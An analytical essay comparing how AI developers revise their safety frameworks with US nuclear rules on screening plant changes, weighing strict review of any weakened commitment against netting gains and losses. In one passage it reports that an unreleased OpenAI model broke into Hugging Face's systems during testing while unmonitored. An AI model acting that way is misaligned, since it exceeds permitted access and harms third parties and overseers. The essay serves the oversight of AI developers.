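# Whether offsetting improvements can excuse a weakened AI safety commitment

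## How AI safety frameworks are revised and what a screening test would ask

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over the models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

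Developers often revise their AI safety frameworks. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them that year, and Google DeepMind had issued four. A single revision may loosen some commitments while tightening or adding others. Whoever reviews it must then decide whether the gains excuse the losses or whether any loss warrants a closer look.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model might gain that would make severe harm more likely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.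 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for the same purpose and, since April 2026, a lower tier for risks that are significant but less than severe.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development of one that reaches the Critical threshold. It must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. This rule is no longer hypothetical, because *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of 1 September 2026, placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

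The remaining parts cover reporting (what the developer tells others about the risks it finds) and governance (who makes the decisions). Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), the company publishes Risk Reports that cover all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board must also approve it when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

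### Hard and soft commitments

A hard commitment states that the developer will or will not do a specific thing under stated conditions, so that outsiders can tell when it is broken. For example, Anthropic says, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." If seven months pass without a report, outsiders can see that Anthropic has broken this commitment.

A soft commitment is a goal, intention or recommendation that the developer can miss without breaking its policy. For example, Anthropic writes about outside scrutiny of those same reports: "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". The company could keep this commitment for years without ever establishing the practice. Both sentences open with "We will", so that phrase doesn't reliably show which kind of commitment a sentence makes.

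Many real commitments fall between these two. Anthropic adds a minimum to its goal on external review by committing to a full review whenever a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. This is a hard commitment in form, but Anthropic's officers, board or trust judge whether the condition holds. OpenAI's rule on halting development has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and which safeguards would be good enough.

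A company can also miss a soft commitment without breaching it. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026, when it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level. This wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

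### Who may change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. About once a year, it also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the reviewer doesn't assess whether changes to the policy were wise.

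At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The clause gives outsiders no role, although The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part in the current rewrite.

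Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The updated version goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which the company does not name. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

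All three clauses set the same procedure for adding a threshold and deleting a promise. Elsewhere, the documents do have rules specifically for weakening a commitment, but these serve narrower purposes. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety goals and will "strive" not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. This is close to a test for weakened commitments, but it applies only to safeguards under the framework, and OpenAI's leadership could rewrite the framework, including this rule, by the ordinary procedure.

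### Mixed revisions and offsets

A mixed revision weakens at least one commitment and strengthens or adds at least one other. The second version of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, is an early example. It added a threshold for models that can speed up AI development, but extended the maximum interval between rounds of capability testing from three months to six. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company had missed the three-month deadline by three days and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

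OpenAI's revision of April 2025 was similarly mixed. The company gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category and set out the safeguards that each threshold calls for. But it also removed persuasion from the framework, to handle it through other policies, and gave safety drills a lower priority. The headline of the Fortune report *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) was about the persuasion change, which it described as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

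Small updates can also weaken some commitments while strengthening others. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing when it redacts the public version. Anthropic notes that its previous report already met this disclosure standard, so the new commitment formalized an existing practice. In a far larger update, version 3.0 of February 2026, the company gave up the unconditional form of a pause commitment that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces back to the first version.

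Real revisions have too many parts to reason about easily, so this section uses an invented example. A developer promises in its framework to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before its staff start using it. In the next version, the developer drops that promise and adds one to publish a quarterly report on the risks of all its models. Both promises are firm commitments, and outsiders do benefit from the reports. The developer presents the revision as an improvement.

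Both measures resemble parts of current frameworks. Google DeepMind permits high-risk internal use of models that reach certain levels of research ability or stealth only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. The quarterly reports resemble Anthropic's Risk Reports. A test before internal use can stop a dangerous model before it has done anything, whereas a report informs people outside the company, possibly months later.

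A model can do damage before its release. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in happened during testing, so a promise to test first does not protect completely, but a quarterly report could only have described the damage afterwards.

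An offset is an improvement that a developer presents as making up for a weakening elsewhere. In the invented revision, the reports are the offset for the lost test. Netting means judging a mixed revision by the balance of its gains and losses instead of judging each loss separately. People often do this without calling it netting. For example, the commentary on Google DeepMind's version 3.1 weighs the changes together and concludes that the update improves the framework overall.

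### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

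The state can, however, seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Oddly, the developer in the invented revision would risk a fine if it kept its testing promise on paper and ignored it, but it meets its duty if it deletes the promise and explains why. SB 53 does set some limits on what a developer can delete, because it requires every framework to address certain topics, including catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer would still have to describe how it manages that risk, but it could describe something weaker than a test.

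New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow the Californian model closely. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish material modifications with their reasons, but does not require them to get permission in advance.

In the European Union, developers may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep a change log that explains how and why they updated their framework, and they send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They also undertake to keep the framework at least at the state of the art. This duty could count against a serious weakening, and it is the closest thing in the three texts to a rule on what a framework must contain. However, none of the three forbids weakening a commitment as such or requires approval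 before a change.

Another gap is that the document that satisfies the law may not be the one the public knows. OpenAI meets its Californian and European duties through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI promises to publish material updates and their justifications within 30 days. When it released that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's specific definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents. A developer that loosened only its voluntary policy might therefore owe the public no legal justification, though that would depend on how regulators read the two documents together.

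### What a screening test would ask

These laws mostly apply after a developer has made its decision, and the companies' own clauses specify who decides but set no standard for the decision. A screening test would come earlier, after a change is proposed but before it is approved. The board, an outside reviewer or a regulator could apply it.

Screening is a quick first test of whether a change needs full review. Evaluation is the full review, in which someone works out how large the change's adverse effects are. (Developers also use "evaluation" in a different sense, for tests of their models.) An adverse effect is any worsening of a protective function, however small. US nuclear plants have worked under a similar two-step rule for decades.

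A revision flagged at screening can still be approved. If the invented revision were flagged, reviewers would ask how often the tests before internal use had caught anything, what staff do with new models in their first weeks, and which other safeguards remain. They might well approve it in the end. If it passed screening, nobody would have to ask these questions. The choice of screening rule therefore determines which changes get this review, and the rule could treat the invented revision in three ways.

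The screening test could flag the revision because removing a test that protected against harm from internal use is an adverse effect. The quarterly reports may matter in the evaluation, but they don't affect whether one takes place.

The screener could weigh the value of regular public reporting against the value of the lost test, find the framework as a whole at least as protective as before, and let the revision through without full review.

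The screening test could instead pass the revision only if the offset meets certain conditions. One possible condition is that the gain and the loss be linked changes, meaning that they depend on each other in function, so a reviewer may assess them together. Another is a floor, a minimum requirement that the developer must meet whatever the offset. The quarterly reports would probably fail the first condition, since a developer can publish them whether or not it tests models before internal use. A developer that replaced that testing with close monitoring from the first hour of internal use would have a better claim, because the monitoring would do at least part of what the testing did.

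## The view that any weakening should trigger review

On the strictest view, the loss of the test before internal use is enough to flag the invented revision, whatever the quarterly reports add.

The United States has a rule of this kind for changes to nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59 (the name gives its place in the federal regulations). It determines which changes an operator may make without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Operators apply the rule using NEI 96-07, guidance published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.

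The current rule and guidance grew out of a dispute. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff and the operators interpreted unclear wording in the old rule differently, and that one of their disagreements was over credit for offsetting improvements. In 1999, the agency amended the rule for the first time in more than 30 years. NEI submitted rewritten guidance in February 2000 and revised it after NRC staff raised further issues. The NRC then endorsed the November 2000 edition.

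### From proposal to licence amendment

An operator's engineers must establish that a proposed change is safe and will work before the operator applies 10 CFR 50.59. The rule then determines only whether the NRC must approve the change before the operator makes it. NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (February 2000 draft) divides the process into applicability, screening and evaluation, followed by a licence amendment for changes that need one.

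At the applicability step, the operator checks whether another rule governs the change. Changes to the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the plant's licence, always need a licence amendment. Maintenance and changes to security and emergency plans have their own rules.

At the screening step, the operator compares the change with the plant's updated safety analysis report, which describes the plant and contains the analyses showing that it can withstand events such as fires, earthquakes and a complete loss of power. The operator looks for adverse effects on design functions, the jobs those analyses rely on the equipment to do. NEI (2016), a discussion draft on digital equipment that repeats the general screening text of NEI 96-07, suggests asking whether the change makes a function less reliable, reduces redundancy, turns an automatic feature into a manual one, or slows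 down a response.

If the operator finds no adverse effects, the change "screens out", and the operator can make it without further evaluation under the rule. Changes with only positive effects normally screen out too. But any change that raises or lowers a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment building, screens in.

Under the NEI draft, a change with any adverse effect "should be screened in", even if its other effects are positive. The operator should then focus its evaluation on what got worse. Screeners disregard the size of an adverse effect because the evaluation will measure it. Operators must also screen each element of a project separately unless the elements are linked, which prevents them from hiding a loss in a large project.

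The operator does the evaluation itself, checking the change against eight criteria. If the change meets none of them, the operator goes ahead, keeps a record and reports the change to the NRC. If it meets any of them, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC can refuse.

### A diesel generator that starts late

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems if outside electricity fails. In an example in the NEI draft, a generator starts in 10 seconds, and a change to its starting relay would increase that to 12 seconds. The plant's analyses of emergency core cooling assume a start within 12 seconds, so they remain valid and the change screens out.

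If the new relay delayed the start to 13 seconds, the change would screen in, even if the operator had already rerun the analyses and shown that the core stays cool, the containment closes and radiation doses remain within their limits. Those analyses belong in the evaluation, where the operator may well find that the change meets none of the eight criteria. The operator could then install the relay without the NRC's approval.

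The generator gets slower in both cases, but 12 seconds is the credited limit, the performance that the plant's safety analyses assume. An operator may let the generator slow to that limit, but needs an evaluation before letting it go past. A change therefore has an adverse effect if it weakens the protection that the analyses assume, and a plant can get slightly worse in the everyday sense without an adverse effect.

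Suppose the new relay also fails less often than the old one. A delay to 13 seconds would still screen in. The operator might believe, perhaps correctly, that a generator that starts a second late but more reliably makes the plant safer overall. Checking this would require estimating how often the old relay would have failed and how much the extra second matters in each kind of accident. A screener who let the change through because it seemed safer on balance would be assuming the result of that analysis before anyone had done it.

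The best argument for strict screening is that properly netting improvements against weakenings takes most of the effort of a review, so it saves little work even when it avoids an unnecessary one. A quick answer is a guess, usually made by the people who want the change. At a nuclear plant, for example, the operator's own staff do the screening. Asking them whether anything got worse leaves some room for wishful thinking, but much less than asking whether the project is good overall.

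Flagging a harmless change is also a less serious mistake for a screener than passing a harmful one. The operator loses some time evaluating the harmless change, but nobody looks at the loss from a harmful change again until something goes wrong.

### Eight separate criteria

NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) sets out the eight criteria as separate questions. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

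1. make an accident more than minimally more frequent
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction
3. increase the consequences of an accident more than minimally
4. increase the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
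8. depart from a method of calculation on which the plant's design or safety analyses rest

One positive answer is enough to trigger review, so the operator never weighs the answers against each other. A change that made an accident more likely would meet the first criterion, even if it also improved the equipment for limiting the accident's effects and so did well on the third.

Suppose an accident is expected once in 10,000 years and would give people nearby a certain dose of radiation. A change doubles the frequency and halves the dose. The expected harm, calculated as frequency times dose, stays the same. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the change still needs the NRC's approval, because doubling the frequency is more than a minimal increase.

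One reason to keep the criteria apart is that engineers design nuclear plants for defence in depth, with several layers of protection that each work even if another fails. Preventing an accident is one layer and containing it is another. A plant that gives up some prevention for better containment depends more on the containment, and the multiplication above leaves this out. If the engineers have overestimated the containment, the plant has lost protection at both layers.

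Another reason is that the multiplication needs numbers, which operators often didn't have. The NRC (1999) reported that, while it was drafting the 1999 rule, many commenters expected operators to judge probabilities qualitatively and wanted the agency to state that it did not expect calculations. An engineer can often tell from experience that a change makes a failure more likely, but without figures it is much harder to tell whether an improvement elsewhere fully makes up for it.

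Operators may still weigh factors within a single criterion. NEI's 2020 guidance lets them do so when judging how likely a software fault is to disable several devices at once. For example, thorough testing, combined with analysis of the states the tests didn't reach, can make up for a lack of operating experience. Operators can weigh these factors together because both are evidence about the same probability. NEI doesn't allow this kind of assessment when an operator replaces the reactor protection system with a digital one.

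The eighth criterion can flag a change that appears to add safety. In an example in NEI's February 2000 draft, a containment building has a design limit of 50 pounds per square inch, and the operator's analysis predicts a peak of 45 during an accident. The operator needs approval to adopt a revised calculation that predicts 40, but not one that predicts 48. The building is the same, but the lower figure increases the calculated margin, which leaves room for later changes that would really weaken the plant. An AI developer would create a similar margin if it rescored its capability tests so that a model landed further below a threshold.

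### Two increases in a radiation dose

Under the third criterion, the consequences of an accident are measured as a radiation dose, and a change that raises the calculated dose has an adverse effect. In the evaluation, the operator then works out whether the increase is more than minimal.

NEI 96-07 has a formula for this. The largest increase that an operator may make without approval is a tenth of the gap between the dose it currently calculates and the regulatory limit:

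allowed increase = 0.1 × (regulatory limit − current dose)

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline that NRC reviewers use for that type of accident. For an accident while handling nuclear fuel, the thyroid dose limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 75 rem. The guidance gives two examples, here called plants A and B.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Current dose | 50 rem | 25 rem |
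| Dose after the change | 70 rem | 65 rem |
| Increase | 20 rem | 40 rem |
| Allowed increase | 25 rem | 27.5 rem |
| Needs NRC approval? | No | Yes |

Plant B is the one that needs approval, even though it would end up with the lower dose. The NRC accepted plant B based on a calculated dose of 25 rem, and an increase of 40 rem would take it far from what the agency reviewed. A good starting position therefore doesn't entitle an operator to give up a large amount of safety margin without approval. By the same logic, an AI developer with a stricter safety framework than its rivals would still face review if it weakened that framework to match theirs.

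Plant A shows that a strict screening test can be combined with a tolerant evaluation. Its dose rises by 40 percent and screening sends the change to evaluation, but the operator still makes the change without asking anyone for approval.

A weakness of the formula is that an operator can take a large loss in small steps. Plant B could go from 25 to 50 rem in one change and from 50 to 65 in an unrelated later one. Neither increase would need approval, because each would be within the allowance at the time. The 75 rem guideline eventually stops such a series. AI developers can revise their frameworks several times a year, so an evaluation that tolerated small losses would need to track the total.

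### What the NRC is changing

The NRC issued Revision 3, the current edition of its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, in June 2021 to clarify the previous edition. The rule itself may soon change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

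The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the July 2026 proposal that covers 10 CFR 50.59, would let operators use probabilistic risk assessment to answer the first two criteria. This is a computer model of the ways a plant could fail and how likely each one is. The NRC did not allow its use for this purpose in 1999, although it recognised that it might later. An operator would calculate how much a change affects the predicted frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. If the increases were small enough, the operator could treat the change as minimal.

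This would allow some netting in the evaluation. The core damage figure is a total for the whole plant, so a change that made one kind of accident more likely and another less likely might leave it unchanged. But the NRC would use the two figures jointly, and better containment reduces releases without making core damage less likely. An operator therefore couldn't offset a more likely core accident with better containment alone. The change would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins and meet the remaining criteria, and the NRC must have accepted the operator's model in an earlier application.

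The proposal is about how operators answer the evaluation criteria. It adds no new way to offset losses with gains at the screening step, so a change that brings both would still go to evaluation.

Public comments closed on 31 August 2026 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). On 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule, so the 1999 criteria should remain in force until then. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) accepted a risk-informed method as an alternative to the 10 CFR 50.59 criteria for plants licensed under a newer, risk-based approach.

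### When the flagged change is an improvement

A rule like this is bound to flag some changes that would make a plant safer overall. According to NEI's February 2000 draft, operators had withdrawn some beneficial changes when they found that they would have to go through the "burdensome license amendment process", and they spent substantial resources every year on lengthy evaluations of insignificant changes. NEI gives no figures, and as the industry's association it had an interest in a lighter rule, so its account doesn't establish how common the problem was. But if an operator drops an improvement to avoid paperwork, the strict test has left the plant less safe than it could have been.

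In 2026 the NRC made a similar complaint about its own rule, which still required review of some improvements after the 1999 amendments. Modern computer models often predict the course of an accident more accurately than the methods in a plant's original safety report. Under the eighth criterion, an operator may need a licence amendment to use such a model, and the agency worries that this discourages operators from adopting better tools. It proposes to let them change methods without approval if they follow an NRC-approved testing programme.

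Defenders of the strict view can reply that flagging a change only requires somebody to examine the part that got worse. In NEI's words, the rule provides "a threshold for regulatory review-not the final determination of safety". The operator has already judged the change safe before starting the process, and the NRC may come to agree, so a flagged change can be one that everyone involved thinks is a good idea.

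This reply is correct but incomplete. If a review is slow and expensive enough, a flag can stop a change as surely as a refusal would. The operators who withdrew their improvements never received a verdict, but the result was the same as if they had been refused.

However, the operators gave up when they learned that they needed a licence amendment, which an operator learns at the end of the evaluation. Screening only commits an operator to an evaluation by its own staff. The complaint about withdrawn improvements is therefore mainly about the evaluation's threshold for requiring an amendment and how slow the NRC's procedure was. The complaint about lengthy evaluations does count against screening that sends too many changes to evaluation.

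In 1999 the NRC responded to both problems by letting operators make changes without its approval if the effect on safety was minimal, and by adopting clearer definitions so that fewer changes needed an evaluation. The guidance that followed still required an evaluation of every change with an adverse effect on a design function, whatever its benefits, so operators could not offset losses with gains at screening. The NRC's experience suggests that regulators should protect improvements by making the review proportionate while keeping the trigger sensitive.

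### Applying the strict test to an AI framework

The hypothetical revision fits the plant procedure quite well, with the developer's safety framework in place of the safety report and its commitments in place of the design functions. Losing the test is an adverse effect, so the revision screens in for further review.

The evaluation would then be much the same as for a more likely accident with better mitigation. The lost test made an incident less likely, whereas the reports could at most help outsiders respond to one. If the reviewers assessed likelihood and consequences separately, as operators must, they would not count the reports when judging whether an incident had become more likely.

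The comparison is weaker for credited limits. The 12 seconds in the diesel example came from an analysis of how a reactor core heats up. AI developers don't have a comparable body of accident analysis, so they can't calculate how many months between tests would be too many. A screener would have to treat the promise itself as the limit. For example, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Publishing every five months instead of every four would stay within that limit, like the generator that slows from 10 seconds to 12, and wouldn't need review. Rewriting the promise to allow nine months would need review, like the 13-second start.

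Under this approach, a screener would also have flagged Anthropic's longer testing interval of October 2024. The company's wish to avoid rushed tests may well have been a good reason for the change, but it belongs in the evaluation that follows screening, as the rerun safety analyses do in the diesel example.

Treating promises as limits makes screening easy, since anyone can compare the old text with the new. It also produces more false alarms than at a nuclear plant, because some of the promised figures will have been stricter than safety required. Developers could not avoid these false alarms by calculating the overall effect on risk. Even the NRC is only now proposing to let operators use such calculations, for two of its eight criteria, after decades of modeling plants that have been running for most of that time.

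The most important difference is who reviews a flagged change. An operator that finds a change meets one of the criteria must take it to an agency that can refuse it. A flagged framework revision may go no further than the developer's own board or, at OpenAI, the chief executive, and California's SB 53 doesn't require any official's approval.

One could conclude that strict screening is hardly worth having at an AI company, because a flag is only as useful as the review that follows it, and reviewers who answer to the people proposing a change will probably approve it. The company would do more paperwork and end up with the same framework it would have had without strict screening. The result might even be worse in one respect, because the company could tell the public that the weakened commitment had passed a full safety review. Nuclear operators also do their own evaluations, but they know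 they must report the change to the NRC.

This argument is a good reason to expect less from screening, but not to prefer netting. If a developer's reviewers can't be trusted to judge one loss fairly after a full review, the same company's quick judgment that its gains outweigh its losses deserves even less trust. Netting at the screening step would give the developer more discretion where nobody can overrule it.

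Without a regulator, it also matters more that outsiders can check the screening themselves. A journalist or researcher with both versions of a framework can see that a testing promise has disappeared and ask whether the company flagged it. They can't check a claim that the new version is at least as protective overall, because that depends on how the company weighed things it may never have written down.

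The objection that review leads to abandoned improvements is also weaker here. Operators withdrew beneficial changes because of a slow procedure at a federal agency. A developer that reviews its own revisions doesn't face that procedure and could probably examine a single weakened commitment in days. If it gave up a real improvement to avoid a few days of review, it can't have valued the improvement much.

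On balance, the absence of a regulator strengthens the case for strict screening over netting, even though it reduces what any screening test can achieve. A developer could make up for some of that reduction by publishing, with each flagged revision, an explanation of what it weakens and why the loss is acceptable. SB 53 already requires a justification for material changes, so the extra work would be small. It would also help if different people proposed and approved each flagged revision. Anthropic's procedure comes closer to this than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's board has to approve what the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose.

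Strict screening has a drawback at AI companies that it largely avoids at nuclear plants. An operator can't run a reactor without a detailed safety report, so it can't escape the rule by describing less. AI developers, however, choose most of what they promise. If they can't drop a hard commitment without a review, they have a reason to make fewer of them, or to word them so loosely that nobody could tell when they had been weakened. This incentive is probably slight if the review is short and internal. It would be stronger if an outside body could refuse the change, but that reform would also do the most to make flagging a change matter.

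## The view that a revision should be judged as a whole

If reviewers judged each revision as a whole, developers would have less reason to avoid hard commitments, because they could later drop one that had stopped being useful as long as the rest of the framework made up for it. The hypothetical revision would pass screening if reviewers thought the quarterly reports were worth at least as much as the lost test.

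The United States applies a version of this view to security at nuclear plants. The view fits there because security measures depend on each other. An officer at a gate can't stop an armed attack alone but can raise an alarm that brings others, while fences and locked doors slow the attackers down. An operator can often get the same protection from a different mix of people and equipment, but if each item were judged separately, every such exchange would count as a loss.

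### The rule for security plans

Changes to security plans fall under 10 CFR 50.54(p) instead of 10 CFR 50.59. The plans cover physical protection, guard training, the response to an attack and, since a later amendment, cyber security. An operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC to make a change that would decrease a plan's effectiveness. It can make any other change without approval but must report it within two months.

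This wording leaves open whether weakening one measure counts as a decrease if the plan as a whole is no worse. The NRC answered this in Generic Letter 95-08, which it sent to every operator after an internal review group recommended letting operators make more of these changes themselves. NRC (1995) explained that the original test was whether the plan's overall effectiveness had decreased, and that "improvements in one area of the program may offset reductions in other areas". Operators could therefore cut back commitments that went beyond the regulations.

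### Three screening questions

Operators could use a form attached to the letter. They wrote down the old and new commitments, along with any offsetting provisions, and then answered three questions:

1. Does the change delete or contradict a regulatory requirement?
2. Would it lower the overall level of protection against the design basis threat?
3. If the NRC has approved alternatives to the usual requirements at this plant, would the change lower the overall level of protection there?

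An operator that could answer no each time, with reasons, didn't need approval.

The operator first answers the question about regulatory requirements. If a change deletes a requirement, improvements elsewhere can't make up for it. The operator considers the overall level of protection only after that, and measures it against the design basis threat, which is the NRC's definition of the attack a plant must be able to defeat.

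The NRC also required operators of plants with approved alternatives to consider why a commitment was in the plan, whether it had counterbalanced something else, and whether the change would upset that balance. Suppose the NRC once let a plant keep a weak stretch of fence in exchange for extra patrols. Ten years later, the patrols look excessive because other plants manage with fewer. If the operator cut them to the usual number, nothing would make up for the weak fence.

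This question is worth asking whenever a developer revises a framework by netting, because each accepted offset then has to make up for a weakened commitment. In the invented revision, the quarterly reports replace the lost test. If the developer drops the reports two years later, a reviewer who compares only the two latest versions will see that a reporting promise has disappeared, but not that it was the last thing the public got in return for the test. A developer that nets therefore needs to keep a record of its earlier trades.

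### What the NRC accepted

The NRC attached ten examples of changes that operators had made without approval. In one, the security plan had required two armed officers whenever staff opened the barrier to let a vehicle into the protected area, the secured zone around the plant. After the change, one armed officer opened the barrier and searched the vehicle while staff in an alarm station watched on closed-circuit television.

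The camera replaces part of what the second officer did. Someone still watches the search and is well placed to send armed responders if anything goes wrong. The NRC also considered the camera about as good a deterrent as the officer. But the camera can't replace the second officer's gun. The NRC allowed plants without a camera to use a second, unarmed officer, so it evidently thought the second gun was worth little.

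The camera didn't have to be new, either. At a plant that already had one covering the gate, the operator would remove an officer and add nothing. The camera would then be a reason to think the officer had been partly redundant, not an improvement that makes up for a loss.

In another example, the operator cuts patrols of the protected area to two per eight-hour shift, with at least one every four hours. The NRC gave three reasons for accepting this: additional patrols "contribute minimally" to security, employees already know to report suspicious people and objects, and a patrol every four hours was sufficient under earlier guidance. None of these is an offset. Employees, for example, were just as alert when patrols were more frequent.

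The other eight examples are similar.

| What the operator gives up | Why the NRC accepted it |
|---|---|
| Training every officer on every weapon at the site | Practice with weapons that an officer never uses doesn't improve the response |
| Protecting all lists of vital equipment as sensitive information | Lists of safety equipment are available from other sources |
| Two levels of security management | The number of guards on duty stays the same |
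| Keeping armed responders free of other duties | They can abandon the extra duties immediately |
| Audits and weapons training within a year of the last | Both remain annual, with minor variations |
| Armed guards at search equipment and in alarm stations | The armed response team stays the same |
| Special controls on doors inside areas that already have them | The response to an outside attack doesn't rely on those doors |
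| A four-wheel-drive patrol vehicle | The operator verifies that its response doesn't rely on one |

None of the eight includes a new measure that does what the old one did. The NRC accepted the changes because it thought the operators were giving up very little. The vehicle gate is the only one of the ten examples that involves a real substitute, and that substitute is partial.

This only weakly supports netting, because a reviewer can conclude, without finding a gain elsewhere, that a commitment was worth little. The same changes could also have passed a strict screening test followed by a lenient evaluation. The letter is often most convincing where its argument doesn't depend on its principle about offsets.

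The relaxed schedule for audits and training let an operator run up to 25 percent late but capped any three consecutive intervals at a total of 3.25 years, a safeguard that AI developers could borrow. A 25 percent allowance on Anthropic's old three-month testing interval would have given about three weeks' grace, more than enough to cover the three-day delay that preceded the company's move to a six-month interval.

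### What the NRC refused

The NRC also listed ten changes that operators could not make without its approval. Among other things, they would have:

- eliminated the secondary alarm station
- cut the number of armed responders below the legal minimum
- let vehicles in without an armed escort if the driver had unescorted access
- let each operator decide when visitors needed an escort
- let an alarm station operator decide whether failed detection equipment called for extra measures

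Eight of the ten failed on the first question because they contradicted a specific provision of the security regulations. The NRC could therefore rule them out with a fixed rule and did not need to weigh anything.

The remaining two contradicted no provision that the NRC named. In one, officers would have qualified with weapons or ammunition different from those they carried on duty. In the other, an operator stopped specifying which security positions would be armed. NRC staff "had to assume" that this made the plan less effective, and told the operator to resubmit it with the armed positions listed.

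The NRC treated vagueness as a loss, even under a rule that lets improvements offset losses. By the same reasoning, a developer would weaken its framework if it replaced a promise to test every model before internal use with a promise to test models "as appropriate", even if it intended to keep testing every model.

### Later guidance on offsets

One of the refused changes concerned doors to vital areas, which contain the equipment a saboteur would most want to reach. If only the lock on such a door was working, the operator would have had 72 hours before it needed to take extra measures. The NRC agreed to this less than four months later in *Reconsideration of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements* (Generic Letter 96-02, 1996). The letter also let operators leave these doors unlocked if staff in both alarm stations could lock them remotely. If the remote locking failed, operators had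 to go back to keeping the doors locked.

The NRC acknowledged that the changes could slightly reduce protection against insiders. In return, it required operators to show in drills that they could still defeat an attack from outside, and to check hand-carried packages for explosives with specialised equipment. Its acceptance rested on these two offsetting conditions and it wanted to check them itself, so it expected most of the changes to need a licence amendment.

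Taylor (1996), the NRC's executive director, told the commissioners in *NRC Generic Letter Titled "Reconsideration of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements"* that staff considered the decrease "acceptably small". All the operators that commented supported the letter. The advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap and private citizens objected that any decrease was unacceptable.

Taylor also explained that random patrols would provide enough control over a door with a failed lock or alarm. Yet the NRC had just accepted fewer patrols, reasoning that extra ones added little. Depending on how it organised its patrols, an operator that relied on both letters might have checked a faulty door only once every four hours. Each change may have been reasonable when the NRC considered it, but the second relied on patrols to control faulty doors, which they hadn't been needed for when the first reduced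 their number.

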